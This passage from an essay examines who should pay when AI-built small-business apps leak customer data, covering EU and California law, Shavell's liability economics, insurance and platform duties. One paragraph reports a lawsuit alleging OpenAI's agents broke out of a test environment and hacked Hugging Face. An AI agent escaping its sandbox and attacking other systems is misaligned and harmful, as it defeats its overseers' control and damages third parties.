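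Other laws fill some of the gap. California's separate breach notification law has no revenue threshold, but it covers only certain data, such as identity numbers and account passwords. A leaked list of names, addresses and phone numbers would not trigger it.

### Few cases so far

We know of no fine or court judgment against the owner or platform of an AI-built app for exposing people's data, though there may be some that nobody has publicised. CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026), a law firm's review of GDPR fines, estimates that the true number of cases is significantly higher than it has on record. We could also have overlooked a published decision if it mentioned a missing access rule but not that an AI wrote the code.

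Regulators seem to focus mostly on larger targets. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026) reports that regulators remain firmly focused on large technology companies. The average fine in the CMS data is about €2.28 million, largely because of a few enormous fines.

The nearest comparison is a fine against a conventional software supplier. *Swedish regulator fines Miljödata SEK 1.8 million over security shortcomings* (Rijo, 2026) reports that intruders reached records on 2.2 million people and went unnoticed for three days. The fine was about 0.8 kronor per person. At that rate, the groomer would pay around 740 kronor, or less than €100. However, regulators don't set fines by the number of people, and the Spaniard in the earlier case paid €1,500 over one person's data. A supplier's fine also doesn't necessarily end the matter for others, since the Swedish regulator was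 still reviewing two municipalities and a region in October.

A US lawsuit against OpenAI may clarify who is responsible for an agent's actions. A public interest group sued the company in September 2026 because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The group argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

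The group relies partly on a California law that took effect in January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the law stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A Californian groomer couldn't use that defence either. But to hold the groomer liable, customers would still have to show that the leak broke some legal duty, and California's privacy law imposes few duties on a shop this small.

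### When the threat of paying does not work

Even a law that covers every small firm may not make owners careful. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared making people pay for harm afterwards with setting safety rules beforehand. He argued that liability deters poorly when those who cause harm can't afford to pay for it or are unlikely to be sued. Victims may not sue because each has lost only a little, or because they can't tell who harmed them.

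All of these problems apply to the groomer. Suppose the booking system has a 2% chance of leaking, each customer is entitled to €100, and a freelancer could find and fix the fault for €300.

| What happens after a leak | What the groomer pays | Expected cost before any leak |
|---|---|---|
| All 900 customers claim, and the groomer can pay | €90,000 | €1,800 |
| All 900 claim, but the groomer has only €10,000 | €10,000 | €200 |
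| Only 20 customers claim | €2,000 | €40 |
| 20 customers would claim, but they can trace only one leak in ten to its source | €200 on average | €4 |

In the first row, the groomer has a good reason to buy the review. In the second, bankruptcy limits what the groomer can lose, so the review is no longer worth its price to the shop. The third row is based on the assumption that most people won't spend an evening on forms and letters for €100. The last row may be the most realistic, because someone who gets a fraudulent text message doesn't know whether the sender found the number through the groomer, a parcel company or an old social media account.

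In many cases, EU law allows a consumer group to bring one claim for all the customers. That would help when each customer's loss is small, but the groomer would still be short of money. Few groups would spend months on a lawsuit to recover €10,000.

Shavell also considered who knows more about the risk. Liability is attractive when the people running an activity understand its dangers better than a regulator could, as is often true of a factory, because they can choose the best precautions themselves. But the groomer knows less about database permissions than almost anyone else involved, and a larger penalty won't help the groomer see the fault. Liability does take little work to administer when nothing goes wrong, whereas an inspector would have to look at every harmless swimming log.

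### Insurance

Insurance could compensate customers harmed by a groomer who has only €10,000, and an insurer could offer a discount to owners who have their systems checked. But if hardly any customers claim, the insurer expects to lose only €4 or €40 and has no more reason than the groomer to ask for a €300 review.

The shop's existing insurance may not cover the leak. Ordinary business liability insurance mainly covers injuries, such as a customer slipping on a wet floor, and damaged property, while data leaks usually require separate cyber cover. Some insurers also exclude losses linked to AI. It could be unclear whether such an exclusion applies to the groomer's leak, because the AI wrote the faulty rule but a human stranger used it months later.

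Reed Smith advises companies to compare their product liability, cyber and technology policies with the new directive and to check the exclusions closely. A large firm can have its lawyers do this, but the groomer would have to ask an insurance broker whether the shop's insurance covers an app of unknown design. The broker would probably send back a form with questions about how the shop controls access to its data.

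### The case for making platforms responsible

A platform has more money than the groomer, understands the risk better, is easier to find, and can fix the same fault for everyone. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 apps it hosts hold customer lists like the groomer's, and each of those has a 2% chance of leaking. We would expect 100 leaks, and compensating the 90,000 people affected at €100 each would cost €9 million. A consumer group might well sue for that much. A €1 million change that prevented all the leaks would cost the platform less than compensation if customers recovered more than a ninth of what they were owed.

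Terms like Lovable's currently have the opposite effect. They can't remove an injured customer's claim under the Product Liability Directive, because the customer never agreed to them and the directive overrides them anyway. But they can affect whether the groomer recovers any money from the platform after paying the customers. Many software contracts limit the supplier's liability to a year's fees. For a groomer paying €25 a month, that would be €300 towards a €90,000 bill.

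The main objection is that platforms would raise their prices or turn amateurs away. If the platform in the example expected to pay the full €9 million and spread it over all its customers, the price of each app would rise from €20 to €110, which would eliminate more than four-fifths of the automations on the 1/v curve from the earlier model. If the platform made the €1 million change instead and it worked, the price would rise only to €30, and two-thirds would survive. So the objection is strong if leaks are hard to prevent but fairly weak otherwise.

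The platform could also charge only the 5,000 owners whose apps hold customer lists. If the platform could not reduce the risk, each owner would pay another €1,800, and the groomer would probably switch to a commercial booking service. That might be the right result, since such a service has staff who look after its database. The builder of a private swimming log would pay nothing extra.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI. One Green member rejected the argument that such rules would hold back innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison suits a leak from a badly written access rule, but it suits the groomer's other mistakes less well. A charger's maker decides everything about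 the charger, while Lovable does not decide what the groomer stores or whom the groomer invites to see it.

Lawmakers could divide the duty along those lines. The platform would have to check whether strangers can read each table and ask the owner, in plain language, whether they should be able to. It would be liable if it skipped the check or got it wrong. The groomer would be liable for answering that strangers may read a table of 900 phone numbers. Each party would then be responsible for what it can judge, although many owners might click through the question as they do with other prompts.

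Platforms might respond to such a duty by giving owners the code to run themselves instead of hosting their apps. The groomer's customers would then be worse off, because no company could scan the app, close the table or pay for the leak.
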